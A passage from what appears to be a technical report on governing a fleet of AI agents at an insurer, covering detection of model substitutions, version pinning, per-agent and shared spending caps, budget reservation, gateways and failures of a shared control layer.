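Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text alone are unreliable for detecting subtle model substitutions. They examined quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it costs less to run. Trained classifiers distinguished quantised models from the originals no better than chance. A standard knowledge test didn't separate them usefully either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% and its quantised version 77.8%. A test comparing the distribution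 of words also did no better than chance when only a fifth of the responses came from the quantised model.

Log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and different hardware can shift the numbers slightly. B3IT shows that output alone can reveal some very small changes. It compares an endpoint with its own past, so differences between the auditor's hardware and the provider's don't matter. For the same reason, it can't detect a host that has served the wrong model since the first day.

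Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect with any of these methods. AgentProv mixed two OpenAI models at random, and its test stopped detecting the substitute model when that model's share of requests fell to half, or to 60% in one pairing. The routing fault that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 affected at most 16% of requests in any hour, so a test like this could easily have missed it.

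A provider that wanted to avoid detection could also recognise the test requests and send them to the original model. Attestation would prevent this. The provider runs the model in protected hardware, which signs a statement of which weights and software produced each answer. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests to a small model. But a customer can't set up attestation alone, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the infrastructure doesn't yet exist at commercial scale.

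| Method | Access it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year, checking hourly | Most endpoints don't provide them |
| B3IT | The first token, at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year, checking hourly | Fails if the first token is hidden |
| AgentProv | Tool choices and a trusted reference | Less than $1 per check | Misses a substitute that answers only some requests |
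| Attestation | The provider's cooperation and special hardware | Small loss of speed, large set-up cost | Not yet available at scale |

An insurer usually has more reason to worry about drift than about a dishonest provider, so the two cheapest methods suit it best if it has the access they require. Neither shows whether a change affects insurance claims, so the insurer could run one of them every hour and repeat its 1,200 test cases after each alarm. It should also repeat the test cases on a schedule, as *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends, because a change can reduce quality without causing errors or delays that ordinary monitoring would catch. Each scheduled comparison can raise a false alarm, and daily comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce about 18 a year.

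### A register of models

To combine test results by model, the insurer has to know which agents use which model. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose an automatically updated register of agents for financial companies. Software scans each agent's files on a schedule and after every configuration change, and records the agent's model, provider, version, tools and instructions, and which other agents' output it uses. The software also checks with the provider for model changes, hourly for the riskiest agents and weekly for the least risky. An alias could therefore point to a new release for days before a low-risk agent's entry changed.

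The register should include the host, because hosts can retire the same model on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September, 143 days later. The register should also include any limits that the provider's terms place on testing. Six of the nine companies in their study restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses on competing products that could discourage it. Most of these clauses are probably not aimed at an insurer testing its own agents, but its lawyers should check.

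Pinned versions make the register more reliable, although some pins guarantee more than others. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can confirm that it is using the same files as before.

### Trying a new release and going back

Testing the summary agent alone would miss the physiotherapy problem. To catch it, the insurer could run 50 old claims through the summary and analysis agents together and compare the average cost of wrist surgery before and after the change. It should also test the new summary agent with the old analysis agent, because the two may run on different releases for a while. Tests of neighbouring agents will miss failures that appear only when three components change, so the insurer also needs a few tests of the complete chain.

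*AI Assurance* rates changing the model and the instructions at the same time as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately first. Otherwise, nobody can tell which change caused a decline.

After these tests, the insurer can move a few agents to the new release and wait before moving the rest. This limits the damage from a serious fault but is a poor way to detect a small one. Ten agents with six test cases each would produce about three failures on the old release and five on the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insurer should therefore run all 1,200 cases on the new release before any live agent uses it, then watch the first ten agents for problems the test cases don't cover.

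Agents that do the same job should switch to a new model together, so that they keep treating customers alike. An agent that checks others should switch later than the agents it checks, so that a new weakness doesn't appear in both at once.

An operator that switches back to an old model also needs to redo the work the new one left in shared memory. If the summary agent has used a new release for two weeks, the analysis agent will keep reading those two weeks of summaries after the switch. Storing the model version with each summary lets the insurer find and redo them. The insurer should practise switching back with one chain of agents while the old version is still available, because it can't return to a retired model.

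### Suspending agents until they pass again

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that an agent stop work immediately when the provider releases a new version of its model. The company would then discard its record of the agent's normal behaviour, retest the agent and restart it only if it passes. Agents in the two highest of three risk tiers could not be exempt.

The record of normal behaviour is made by converting the agent's written reasoning into numbers with an embedding model and averaging them. Building a new record takes at least 500 test runs for each agent in the highest tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. People must review at least 10% of the runs. The formula for an agent's tier includes the harm it could do, its autonomy and its tools, but not how many other agents rely on its output.

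Suppose all 200 of the insurer's agents share one model, with 20 in the highest tier, 80 in the middle and 100 in the lowest. A new version would require 31,000 test runs, and people would have to review 3,100 of them. At five minutes each, the reviews would take one person more than six weeks. The suspended agents would do no work until the reviews were finished, which could be worse for customers than a slightly different model, especially after a storm.

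Suspending an agent also affects the agents that depend on it. Under the proposal, a failed agent blocks all its direct and indirect dependents, but the blocking formula doesn't include suspended agents. If only the summary agent were suspended, the analysis agent could keep calculating trends from old summaries. The paper's simulation doesn't show how this would work in practice, because it used no language models and didn't simulate a version change. It covered 17 agents and one failure, which blocked only the six agents that depend on the failed one, as the rule requires.

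Pinned versions avoid most of this disruption, because the insurer can test the new release while its agents keep using the old one. It would then suspend agents only as an emergency measure, for changes it didn't choose. The insurer could also test similar agents as a group, with a few extra tests for each agent's job. That would take far fewer than 31,000 runs, but it might miss a fault that affects only one agent.

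### Pinning or automatic updates?

Automatic updates bring improvements without any work, including better resistance to malicious instructions. If a new release is much harder to trick with text hidden in a claim document, agents that follow an alias get this protection immediately. Pinned agents remain vulnerable until the insurer finishes its tests, so six weeks of testing means six more weeks of exposure. Some safety fixes reach pinned agents anyway because the provider makes them in its filters rather than in the model, but the insurer can't count on this.

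The insurer could shorten the delay with a faster procedure for urgent fixes. It would first test only the most serious risks, such as private data leaving the company, then move the exposed agents within a day or two and finish the other tests afterwards. The intake agent would move first because it reads documents from outside the company.

Pinning also works only until the provider retires the model. Kim found that most developers replaced retired models only after the shutdown, which suggests that a pin without a deadline often ends in a rushed change. The insurer could set a date for testing each new release, well before the old one retires. It could also run a test copy of each important agent on the alias, with old claims and no access to live systems, to find many problems before it has to switch.

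An operator can pin the model version for some agents and let others update automatically. Automatic updates are reasonable for an agent that drafts internal notes for a person to read and correct. The summary agent needs a pinned version because the analysis agent uses its output in calculations.

Using two models across the fleet would reduce the chance that every agent gets worse at once, but would make small declines harder to detect. With 100 agents on each model, the insurer would have 600 test runs per release instead of 1,200. It could still detect a fall from 95% to about 91%, but it would miss the fall to 92% more than one time in five unless it wrote more test cases.

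## Why do per-agent spending caps fail to limit the total, and what does limit it?

An upgrade that makes every agent more expensive can push a fleet over budget while each agent stays well below its own cap. The insurer's agents typically spend $15 a day each, or $3,000 in total. In one of Xu and Wu's tests, a newer model used 36% more tokens per request than its predecessor. If all 200 agents moved to such a model at the same price per token, they would spend $4,080 a day, over the $4,000 budget. Each agent would spend $20.40 against a cap of $50.

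### What 200 caps add up to

Together, the caps permit 200 × $50 = $10,000 a day, two and a half times the budget.

If every agent has the same cap, the highest cap that guarantees the total stays within budget is $4,000 / 200 = $20. Suppose that on the day after a storm, the 60 claims agents have $45 worth of work each and the other 140 agents have $8 worth each. All of this work would cost $3,820, which is within the budget. With a $20 cap, the claims agents stop after spending a total of $1,200, and the others spend $1,120. More than half of the claims work has to wait while $1,680 of the budget goes unspent. The insurer could give the claims agents a higher cap and the others a lower one, but it would have to predict which agents will be busy.

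A company can instead keep loose caps and rely on its agents not all being busy on the same day. Whether this works depends on how closely their spending moves together. Suppose each agent spends $15 on average, with a standard deviation of $10. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only $141, so a $4,000 day would practically never happen. If any two agents' spending has a correlation of 0.2, it is much larger:

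10 × √(200 × (1 + 199 × 0.2)) ≈ $903

The fleet would then exceed $4,000 on about 13% of days, assuming daily totals follow a bell curve. Storms, model changes and price rises affect many agents at once, so some correlation is likely.

### One request, 156 agents

The number of agents can also grow during the day. If an agent starts five sub-agents, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more, one request produces 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With a $50 cap each, they can spend $7,800 in total. If all 200 of the insurer's agents did the same, 31,200 agents could spend $1.56 million. To keep the total within $4,000, the insurer would have to cap each agent below 13 cents, which is less than some single calls cost.

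Anthropic's toolkit avoids this within one session by counting sub-agents' spending towards the parent's cap, if the developer has set one. But a cap on each session doesn't limit the total when a fault keeps opening new sessions. Suppose two agents thank each other for every message, and each reply opens a session that costs 20 cents. At one reply every ten seconds, they spend $720 in ten hours, although no session costs more than 20 cents.

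### Three agents and the last $10

A shared balance avoids the waste of fixed caps. Every agent checks the same $4,000 balance before making a call, so agents that need more can spend what others leave unused. But checking the balance and charging it are separate steps, and other agents can act in between.

Suppose $10 remains, and three agents are each about to make a call that costs $4. All three read the balance before any has paid, and each finds enough for its own call. Because of this race condition, all three calls go ahead and the fleet spends $12.

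If the software records each charge as soon as a call ends, and each agent makes one call at a time, the fleet can overshoot its budget by at most one call per agent. With 200 agents and 50-cent calls, that is just under $100. If the balance comes from billing data that arrives late, the overshoot is much larger, roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service records a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later.

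After the storm, the insurer's agents spend $6,000 over 12 hours, or $500 an hour. They reach the budget after eight hours. If the cost data is four hours old, the insurer doesn't find out until the agents have finished for the day.

Retries can also multiply the cost of a call. If a request times out, the agent's software sends it again, even though the provider may have already generated an answer and charged for it. If a connection library, the agent's harness and the orchestrator each make up to four attempts, one failing call can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. A shared balance has to count every attempt, including those that returned nothing.

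### Khan's catalogue of overspending

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues reports of agents overspending, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. Of the 110 entries, Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026. In another 28, project maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline.

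Most of the losses were modest. The largest was about $2,150 for one user, and a user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days. Projects often fixed these faults within a day or two, but in every case Khan found, at least one user had already paid for an overrun. This is partly a result of the method, since people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

Khan selected well-known projects that either offered a budget setting or had a report of overspending, then searched them for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The catalogue therefore shows that overspending recurs in independent projects, but not how common it is. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without those terms, Khan found similar reports in 12, though only one person classified that sample.

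Two people independently sorted the rows of the main catalogue into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Their agreement was high, at 0.837 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that score doesn't directly support the count of 63 confirmed incidents, which comes from a different sorting that can't be reproduced by filtering the published labels. When two people sorted the rows by cause, agreement was only 0.44, so the following counts are approximate.

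| Cause | Rows |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Prompts that keep growing | 13 |
| Stored data that keeps growing | 13 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 |
| Delegation and fan-out | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Only 11 of the 110 rows concern fan-out. Khan's abstract calls these 11 incidents, but the table includes feature requests, so there may be fewer confirmed cases. A working per-agent cap would have stopped many of the other overruns, particularly the retry loops. It would have helped less where the software miscounted costs, because a cap that undercounts spending stops the agent too late.

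### A $50,000 hour and a budget spent in four months

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes a much larger loss that was also caused by one agent. The loss is the headline of Pogorelec's (2026) news story about the report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill's (2026) *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* recounts the details. A financial services company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. No attacker was involved, but the agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions.

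That is about $3.33 a call, at more than four calls a second. A $50 cap checked before each call would have stopped the agent after 15 calls, or about four seconds. If the cost data had lagged by ten minutes, the company would have lost more than $8,000 before the cap took effect. The cap would also have had to count every kind of charge, because one that counts only tokens misses fees for other paid tools. Churchill describes cloud charges without separating model use from other services.

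The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* describes an even larger overrun on a single project. The author-matching job went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of less than $200,000, and Amazon didn't notice for five months. Here too, a limit on the one job would have been enough to prevent the overrun.

At Uber, by contrast, the problem was total spending. Fortune (2026) described reports that the company had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging employees to use AI with a leaderboard that ranked teams by usage. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Spending on one tool doesn't count towards the limit on another. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer who uses two tools could therefore spend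 up to $36,000 a year.

Like the insurer's caps, Uber's new rule sets no total. It limits each person's spending on each tool, so 1,000 engineers with two tools each could spend $36 million a year. The lack of a total is less risky here than with agents, because a company's headcount can't grow 156-fold in an afternoon. Uber's overspending is evidence that many ordinary users can exhaust a budget together. It doesn't test whether individual caps would have prevented this, because Uber introduced them in response.

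### Setting the money aside first

The remedy for the race is to reserve the cost of a call before making it:

1. **Estimate.** The software calculates the most that the call could cost.
2. **Reserve.** In one indivisible operation, it checks that the balance covers this amount and subtracts it. No other agent can read the balance between the check and the subtraction.
3. **Call.** The agent makes the call only if the reservation succeeded.
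4. **Settle.** The software returns whatever the call didn't use.

Suppose $10 is left and agents try to make three $4 calls. Two agents reserve $4 each, which leaves $2, so the software refuses the third call and the fleet spends $8.

For a call to a model, the maximum is:

maximum cost = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

At gpt-6-astra's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a call with 40,000 input tokens and an output limit of 16,000 could cost up to $0.40 + $0.80 = $1.20. If the answer uses only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.50, and $0.70 returns to the balance.

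Khan tested the race with three sub-agents that shared a tiny budget and called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call normally cost 23 thousandths of a cent, the unit used in the table, and the software estimated a maximum of 31. In the split design, each sub-agent received a third of the budget before it started.

| Design | Budget | Calls allowed | Average spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
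| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservation, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservation, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 (much shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unlocked counter overspent every time, while the three disciplined designs never overspent. Khan wrote the faulty code to reproduce the problem and used settings that made the trials almost identical, so the result shows how the race works, but not how often it happens in real systems. However, the unlocked counter was safe whenever the budget was large enough for all three calls, so such a fault can go unnoticed until money is short.

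Each share of the split budget of 60 was 20, less than the estimate of 31, so all the work was refused and the total stayed within the limit. A low rate of overspending is weak evidence that a control is useful unless the operator also knows how much work the control allowed.

Khan's main proposal is a Rust library in which the compiler rejects any program that uses the same budget twice. This protects developers who would otherwise forget to lock their spending counter, but it doesn't limit spending any better than a correctly locked counter. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python did just as well.

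When a control checks spending matters more than the programming language it is written in. In another test, with a two-cent cap, five common controls each overspent in all 30 trials. Three, in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns, which is a poor measure of cost. The other two tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call returned, so they let through one call too many. Khan's library, which reserved the money before each call, never overspent.

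### What over-reservation costs

The locked counter let one sub-agent make its call and blocked the other two, although the budget had room for two calls at their real price of 23. Overestimating the price of a call blocks work that the budget could pay for, and underestimating it lets the fleet overspend.

Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. A version that learned from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.1, but added one to two seconds to each call, or about a minute for an agent that makes 50 calls in a row.

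Khan calculates that a company with 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve about $3,000 a day for $500 worth of work. The $3,000 is the sum of all reservations made during the day, but the software returns the unused part of each one, so the excess held at any moment depends on how many calls are running. If the insurer's 200 agents each have one $1.20 reservation for a call that will cost 50 cents, the excess is $140, or 3.5% of the daily budget. This excess makes no difference in the morning, and near the limit an agent can often wait a few seconds and try again.

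A crash is harder to handle, because if an agent stops before it settles a reservation, the money stays out of use until somebody releases it. The software could release reservations automatically after ten minutes, but a call that is still running will then spend money that another agent has reserved. The insurer can avoid this by giving calls a shorter time limit than reservations, as long as the provider also stops work when a call times out.

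### Sharing a balance or splitting it

An orchestrator can also give each sub-agent a share of the budget. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does this for tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent delegates work, the library subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's budget. If the parent has a limit on any of these resources, the sub-agent must have one too.

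Subtracting each sub-agent's budget from its parent's controls fan-out, which attenuating credentials does not. If an orchestrator with $50 gives $9 to each of five sub-agents, it keeps $5. However many more agents those five start, all of them together, including the orchestrator, can't spend more than $50. Split equally among 156 agents, that would be 32 cents each.

The guarantee depends on correct arithmetic. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $10 that handed over −$5 would have ended up with $15. That version also kept running agents after the dollar budget was exhausted. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. The library still has no model prices, so the application has to report each dollar charge, and a developer who forgets this has no dollar limit. The paper's experiments test whether agents obtain a customer's confirmation before making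 changes, so they provide no evidence about the budget feature.

Concordat also limits the length of the next answer to the number of tokens left in the budget. If the budget also counts input tokens, a long prompt can still exceed it. For example, an agent with 2,000 tokens left could send a 40,000-token prompt and receive a 2,000-token answer.

Splitting the budget avoids race conditions because no two agents draw on the same money, and it works even if the agents run on different machines. But money can end up with the wrong agent. In Khan's test, three separate shares of 20 were each too small to pay for a call, while a shared 60 paid for at least one. An orchestrator can reduce the waste by giving sub-agents small amounts, topping them up, and taking back what they don't use.

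A shared balance avoids this but favours whichever agent asks first. Khan ran four sub-agents on Rig, a Rust framework, with a shared budget of five cents. They spent four cents in total, but one completed 11 calls while the others completed 4, 6 and 2. At the insurer, a reporting job that starts at midnight could use most of the day's budget before the claims department opens. To prevent this, the insurer could guarantee the claims agents $1,500 and let all departments compete for the other $2,500.

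Splitting each top-level agent's allowance among its sub-agents doesn't limit the fleet's total if every top-level agent still starts the day with $50. The 200 top-level agents and their sub-agents could together spend $10,000. The top-level allowances must also come out of the fleet's $4,000 budget.

### Charging every level at once

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a runtime system with hierarchical budgets, in which agents run as processes that can start child processes. An operation needs both permission and enough room in the budget.

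In a hierarchical budget of the usual kind, each charge counts against the agent that incurs it and everything above it. Suppose a sub-agent wants to reserve $1.20 for a call:

| Level | Limit for the day | Spent or reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date-checking sub-agent | $2 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Summary agent and its sub-agents | $50 | $22 | $28 |
| Claims department | $2,500 | $2,499.50 | $0.50 |
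| All 200 agents | $4,000 | $3,600 | $400 |

The software refuses the call because the claims department has only 50 cents left. The fleet's limit holds even if the limits below it add up to more, so the insurer can keep the $50 caps as protection against loops.

The software must reserve the money at all four levels or at none. If it reserves at the first two and then finds no room at the third, it has to undo the earlier reservations. If it fails before undoing them, that money stays reserved and can't be spent. Every call in the fleet also has to update the top-level balance, which can become a bottleneck.

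If the insurer runs ten copies of its budget software and each enforces a $4,000 limit without a central balance, together they would permit $40,000 of spending. The copies can instead borrow from a central balance in blocks of $50, so that most calls don't need to contact it and at most $500 sits idle. Khan outlines such a lending service but hasn't tested it in production, and the main version of the Rust library works only within a single program.

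### Gateways and provider caps

A gateway is a convenient place to keep the balance because many agents' calls already pass through it. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Anthropic Claude apps gateway for AWS for enterprise workloads* (2026) describes one for developers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. For every request, the gateway verifies the developer's token, looks up their identity and groups, checks the spending cap that applies and forwards the request. The developer's software reports usage afterwards. If the gateway updates its totals only then, several simultaneous requests could all pass the check, as in the race for the last $10.

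A gateway also can't limit calls that bypass it. An old access key in a configuration file may let an agent contact the model provider directly, and fees for document scanning or map data usually go to other companies. The insurer could give the provider's keys only to the gateway, so that agents can't call a model without going through it, but would still need a separate limit for other paid services.

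Khan considers provider-side caps stronger than any check in the customer's own software, because the customer's code can't bypass them. But they are less precise. A cap on the whole account can't stop one department from using up another's budget, and it covers only one provider. If the insurer uses two providers and sets a $4,000 cap with each, it has permitted $8,000 in total.

Provider caps can also act late. Automatic budget actions in Amazon's cloud run only when the budget data refreshes. InfoQ reports a practitioner's calculation that someone with a stolen key could spend for hours before the action took effect, long enough to run up an entire $14,000 bill. The insurer can react sooner by estimating its spending from its own token counts and the provider's prices, then correcting the estimate when the bill arrives. An alarm on the number of calls would be faster still, and would have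 caught the accounting agent that made four calls a second.

### Costs that nobody knows in advance

Reservation works only if the estimate is at least as high as the real cost. Hidden reasoning makes that cost hard to estimate because, as Khan reports, it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. At $50 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents, and reasoning 50 times as long would add $1.25.

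If the provider's output limit includes reasoning, the software can still calculate a maximum cost, but it is usually far too high. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the real cost on such work. If the limit covers only the visible answer, the formula for the maximum no longer holds. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning first, with reservation as a second layer.

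The final cost can also be wrong. If an agent cancels an answer before it has fully arrived, the message with the token count may never come, and the software may return too much money to the balance. Khan found four reports of missing or incorrect usage data in the Pydantic AI framework.

Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a two-cent budget and a provider that reported only part of the real usage. When the provider reported half, 666 sessions overspent. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. Comparing the balance with the true bill after every three calls reduced the overspending to 593 sessions and an average of 23%. Real bills seldom arrive that quickly, so the insurer would do better to keep the full reservation whenever usage data is missing and return the difference after checking the bill.

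### When the money runs out halfway

A hard limit usually interrupts work in progress. Suppose the insurer's 200 agents are each halfway through a $3 task when the balance reaches zero. They have spent $300 on unfinished work, and if they have to start again the next day, the insurer pays that $300 twice.

An interruption can do more damage when it leaves a payment unrecorded. An agent might pay a roofer for a repair and then have no budget left for the model call that records the payment. The next morning, another agent finds the claim still marked unpaid and pays the roofer again. Zhang's design addresses this problem by recording what an agent is about to do before it contacts an outside service. If the system crashes before the result is clear, it marks the result as unknown instead of automatically repeating the action. The insurer could treat an agent that runs out of budget the same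 way, and could have ordinary software record payments so that this step needs no model.

Concordat ends a run with the status "out of budget" and supplies a result for any tool call still waiting, so the conversation can continue later. To continue, the agent usually has to send the earlier conversation to the model again, which would cost another 40 cents on gpt-6-astra if that conversation were 40,000 tokens long.

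The insurer can avoid most interruptions by refusing new tasks before the money runs out. If no task costs more than $3 and each of the 200 agents works on one at a time, $600 is enough to finish every task under way. The software would therefore stop accepting new tasks once $600 remains. On a typical day the agents would need about half of that, so roughly $300 that could have paid for more work would go unspent.

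It should also decide in advance who may raise the limit. The claims agents are most likely to run out of money after a storm, when customers with damaged roofs need them most. An alert at $3,000 would give a finance manager time to approve more spending, or to pause the reporting agents, before the fleet stops accepting claims.

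## What does it take to run these controls together, and where do they fall short?

The insurer's label checks, authorisation server, model register and budget service all need to establish which agent is making a call, who is responsible for that agent and which task the call belongs to. If the insurer builds them as four separate projects and each identifies agents in its own way, the same agent may end up with four names, and nobody can connect its spending with the data it sent.

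### Five shared parts

| Shared part | Restricted data | Credentials | Model changes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and owners | Which agents can reach outside recipients | Who can say whether an agent still needs a permission | Which agents use the same model | Which department pays |
| One task identifier | Connects the agent that read the data with the agent that sends it | Ties a token to one claim | Links each summary to the model that wrote it | Adds up the cost of sub-agents and retries |
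| Enforcement points | Refuse a post to the dashboard | Refuse a record outside the claim | Refuse an untested model | Refuse a call the balance can't cover |
| Joined-up logs | Find everyone who received a leaked fact | Find which agent used a token | Find the summaries to redo | Find what used up the budget |
| A way to stop a group of agents | Prevents further copies | Cancels every token derived from a bad one | Suspends all agents on a faulty release | Stops an agent and everything it started |

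In its Agentic AI Lens, a set of practices for running agents, AWS recommends that companies keep an inventory of all their agents. According to *AGENTOPS03-BP04 Implement organizational agent portfolio management and governance at scale*, the inventory should include each agent's owner and monthly cost, the agents and systems that call it, and those it calls. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) describes an AWS registry that can also list agents in other providers' clouds or on a company's own machines.

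A registry contains only the agents that somebody registers. The insurer could find missing ones by checking its gateway's logs for callers that aren't in the registry. It could also issue credentials only to registered agents. AWS warns that heavy approval processes encourage teams to go around them, so registering an agent should be quick. AWS suggests that large companies have a central council run the registry and control an emergency stop, while each business unit registers its own agents and sets their permissions.

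A task identifier achieves little if each agent keeps its own records. Microsoft discovered this while building TokenOps, an open-source system that limits what a task can cost. Two agents shared one identifier and a $2 budget, but each counted its own spending from zero in its own memory, so together they could spend $4. The system had passed every test. Microsoft fixed it by moving the count to a ledger that both agents read and write.

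Shared memory makes it harder to follow a task. When the insurer's analysis agent reads summaries from 400 claims, its report doesn't belong to any one claim. The report needs its own identifier, with links to the identifiers of all 400 claims. Without those links, an investigator who finds a diagnosis on the dashboard can trace it to the analysis agent but no further.

Enforcement points work only if agents can't bypass them. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking budgets at the gateway, outside the agent's own loop. The insurer should also block its agents' network access to everything except the gateway and approved tools. It can test this block by regularly trying to reach a model provider directly from an agent's machine. These attempts should fail.

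To stop a group of agents, the insurer needs a list of its members. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an orchestrator should also stop its sub-agents, and that every agent should have a time limit in case the stop signal doesn't arrive. But the insurer may need to stop agents that have no common orchestrator, such as all those using a faulty model release. The inventory can supply that list if it also includes temporary sub-agents.

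### A budget limit that causes a leak

Controls that work separately can interfere with one another. Suppose the insurer prohibits sharing medical records with outside companies, except for its main model provider, which is bound by a strict contract. A second provider is cheaper but has no such contract. The gateway's budget rule switches agents to the cheaper provider once they have spent 80% of the day's $4,000, so agents handling medical records could send them to a company that isn't allowed to receive them.

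| Time | What happens | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | After a storm, the agents start work and spend $500 an hour | The budget has plenty of room |
| 12:00 | Spending reaches $3,000 and the finance manager gets an alert | The manager is in a meeting, and an alert doesn't pause anything |
| 12:24 | Spending reaches $3,200 and the gateway switches all 200 agents to the second provider | This is what the budget rule requires |
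| 12:25 | The intake agent sends a medical record to the second provider | The label checks cover tools and the dashboard, but not calls to a model |
| 13:00 | The hourly test for model changes finds nothing | It tests the pinned model, which no agent is using |
| 18:00 | The agents finish, having spent $3,760 | The total is within the budget |
| 6:00 the next day | The gateway switches back, and the analysis agent reads summaries from both models | Every summary has the right format |

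The total assumes the cheaper model costs a fifth as much, so the agents spend $100 an hour after the switch. If they handle ten injury claims an hour, 56 medical records go to a provider that shouldn't have them. The cost trends may also shift, as they did when the summary agent's alias moved to a new release. The finance department's report shows only that the day came in under budget.

The example is invented, but its first step is ordinary. Microsoft designed TokenOps to switch a task to a cheaper model at about 80% of its budget and tell the agent to answer from what it already has. In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a task from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and 26 tasks succeeded within their cap, compared with 18 without TokenOps. The trials compared TokenOps only with no spending control, so they don't show whether switching models works better than an ordinary cap. TokenOps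 doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

The insurer can prevent the leak by changing the order of the gateway's checks. The gateway should first exclude every provider that isn't allowed to receive data with the call's label, then exclude every model the insurer hasn't tested for that agent, and only then compare prices. If no model is left, the call waits. Over-labelling makes calls wait more often, because harmless text marked as restricted can't go to the cheaper provider either.

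Switching to a cheaper model from the main provider would avoid the leak, and the change of version would do less harm if the insurer had tested that model beforehand. The insurer could also slow the agents down. AWS recommends gradually limiting the rate of calls as spending approaches the budget, which changes neither the model nor the recipient of the data. But to stretch the last $800 until 18:00, the agents would have to work at less than a third of their normal speed on a day when many customers need help.

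Slowing down also affects credentials. The summary agent's ten-minute token may expire while its call is waiting, and if the agent retries, it adds to the queue. The authorisation server should therefore issue the token just before the call starts. Interactions like these are hard to predict from a description of each control. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults, such as delayed responses and missing sub-agents, into a test copy of the whole system. The insurer could also test a nearly exhausted budget this way.

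### When the central layer fails

A shared layer also creates a shared point of failure. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* warns that when the central software that coordinates agents fails, it "takes every agent with it." Suppose each call needs the gateway, the authorisation server, the label service and the budget service, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are available 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time. The fleet would then stop for almost three hours a month, compared with about 43 minutes if it depended on only one service.

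AWS recommends running backup copies in separate data centres, letting agents finish work in progress during a brief outage, and giving an agent's tasks to another agent if the first stops reporting its status. The last two recommendations can conflict, because an agent that has lost contact with the central software may still be able to reach the payment system. If it pays a roofer and its replacement then completes the same task, the roofer gets paid twice.

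The payment system can prevent this by refusing a second payment with the same task identifier and purpose. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. AWS's *Appendix A*, which lists the practices in the lens, rates the lack of idempotent task execution as a high risk.

A compromised gateway could do more damage than a gateway outage. A gateway can read every prompt that passes through it, and it often holds the keys to every model provider. The theft of Drift's tokens from Salesloft showed how much a single store of credentials can expose. An attacker who controlled the insurer's gateway could read medical records, change the budget rules and delete the evidence.

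The insurer can limit this by not giving the gateway every power. The authorisation server should keep the key that signs tokens, so that the gateway can check a token but not create one. The medical records database should authorise each request itself instead of relying on the gateway's decision. Logs should go to a separate system where the gateway can add entries but not edit them, and two people should have to approve any change to the rules. These measures make the system more expensive to run, and they don't stop a compromised gateway from copying the text that passes through it.

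Logs can also leak private data. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, along with the relevant context, so that failures can be reconstructed. At the insurer, such a log would contain the roofer's epilepsy diagnosis several times, where developers looking for software faults could read it.

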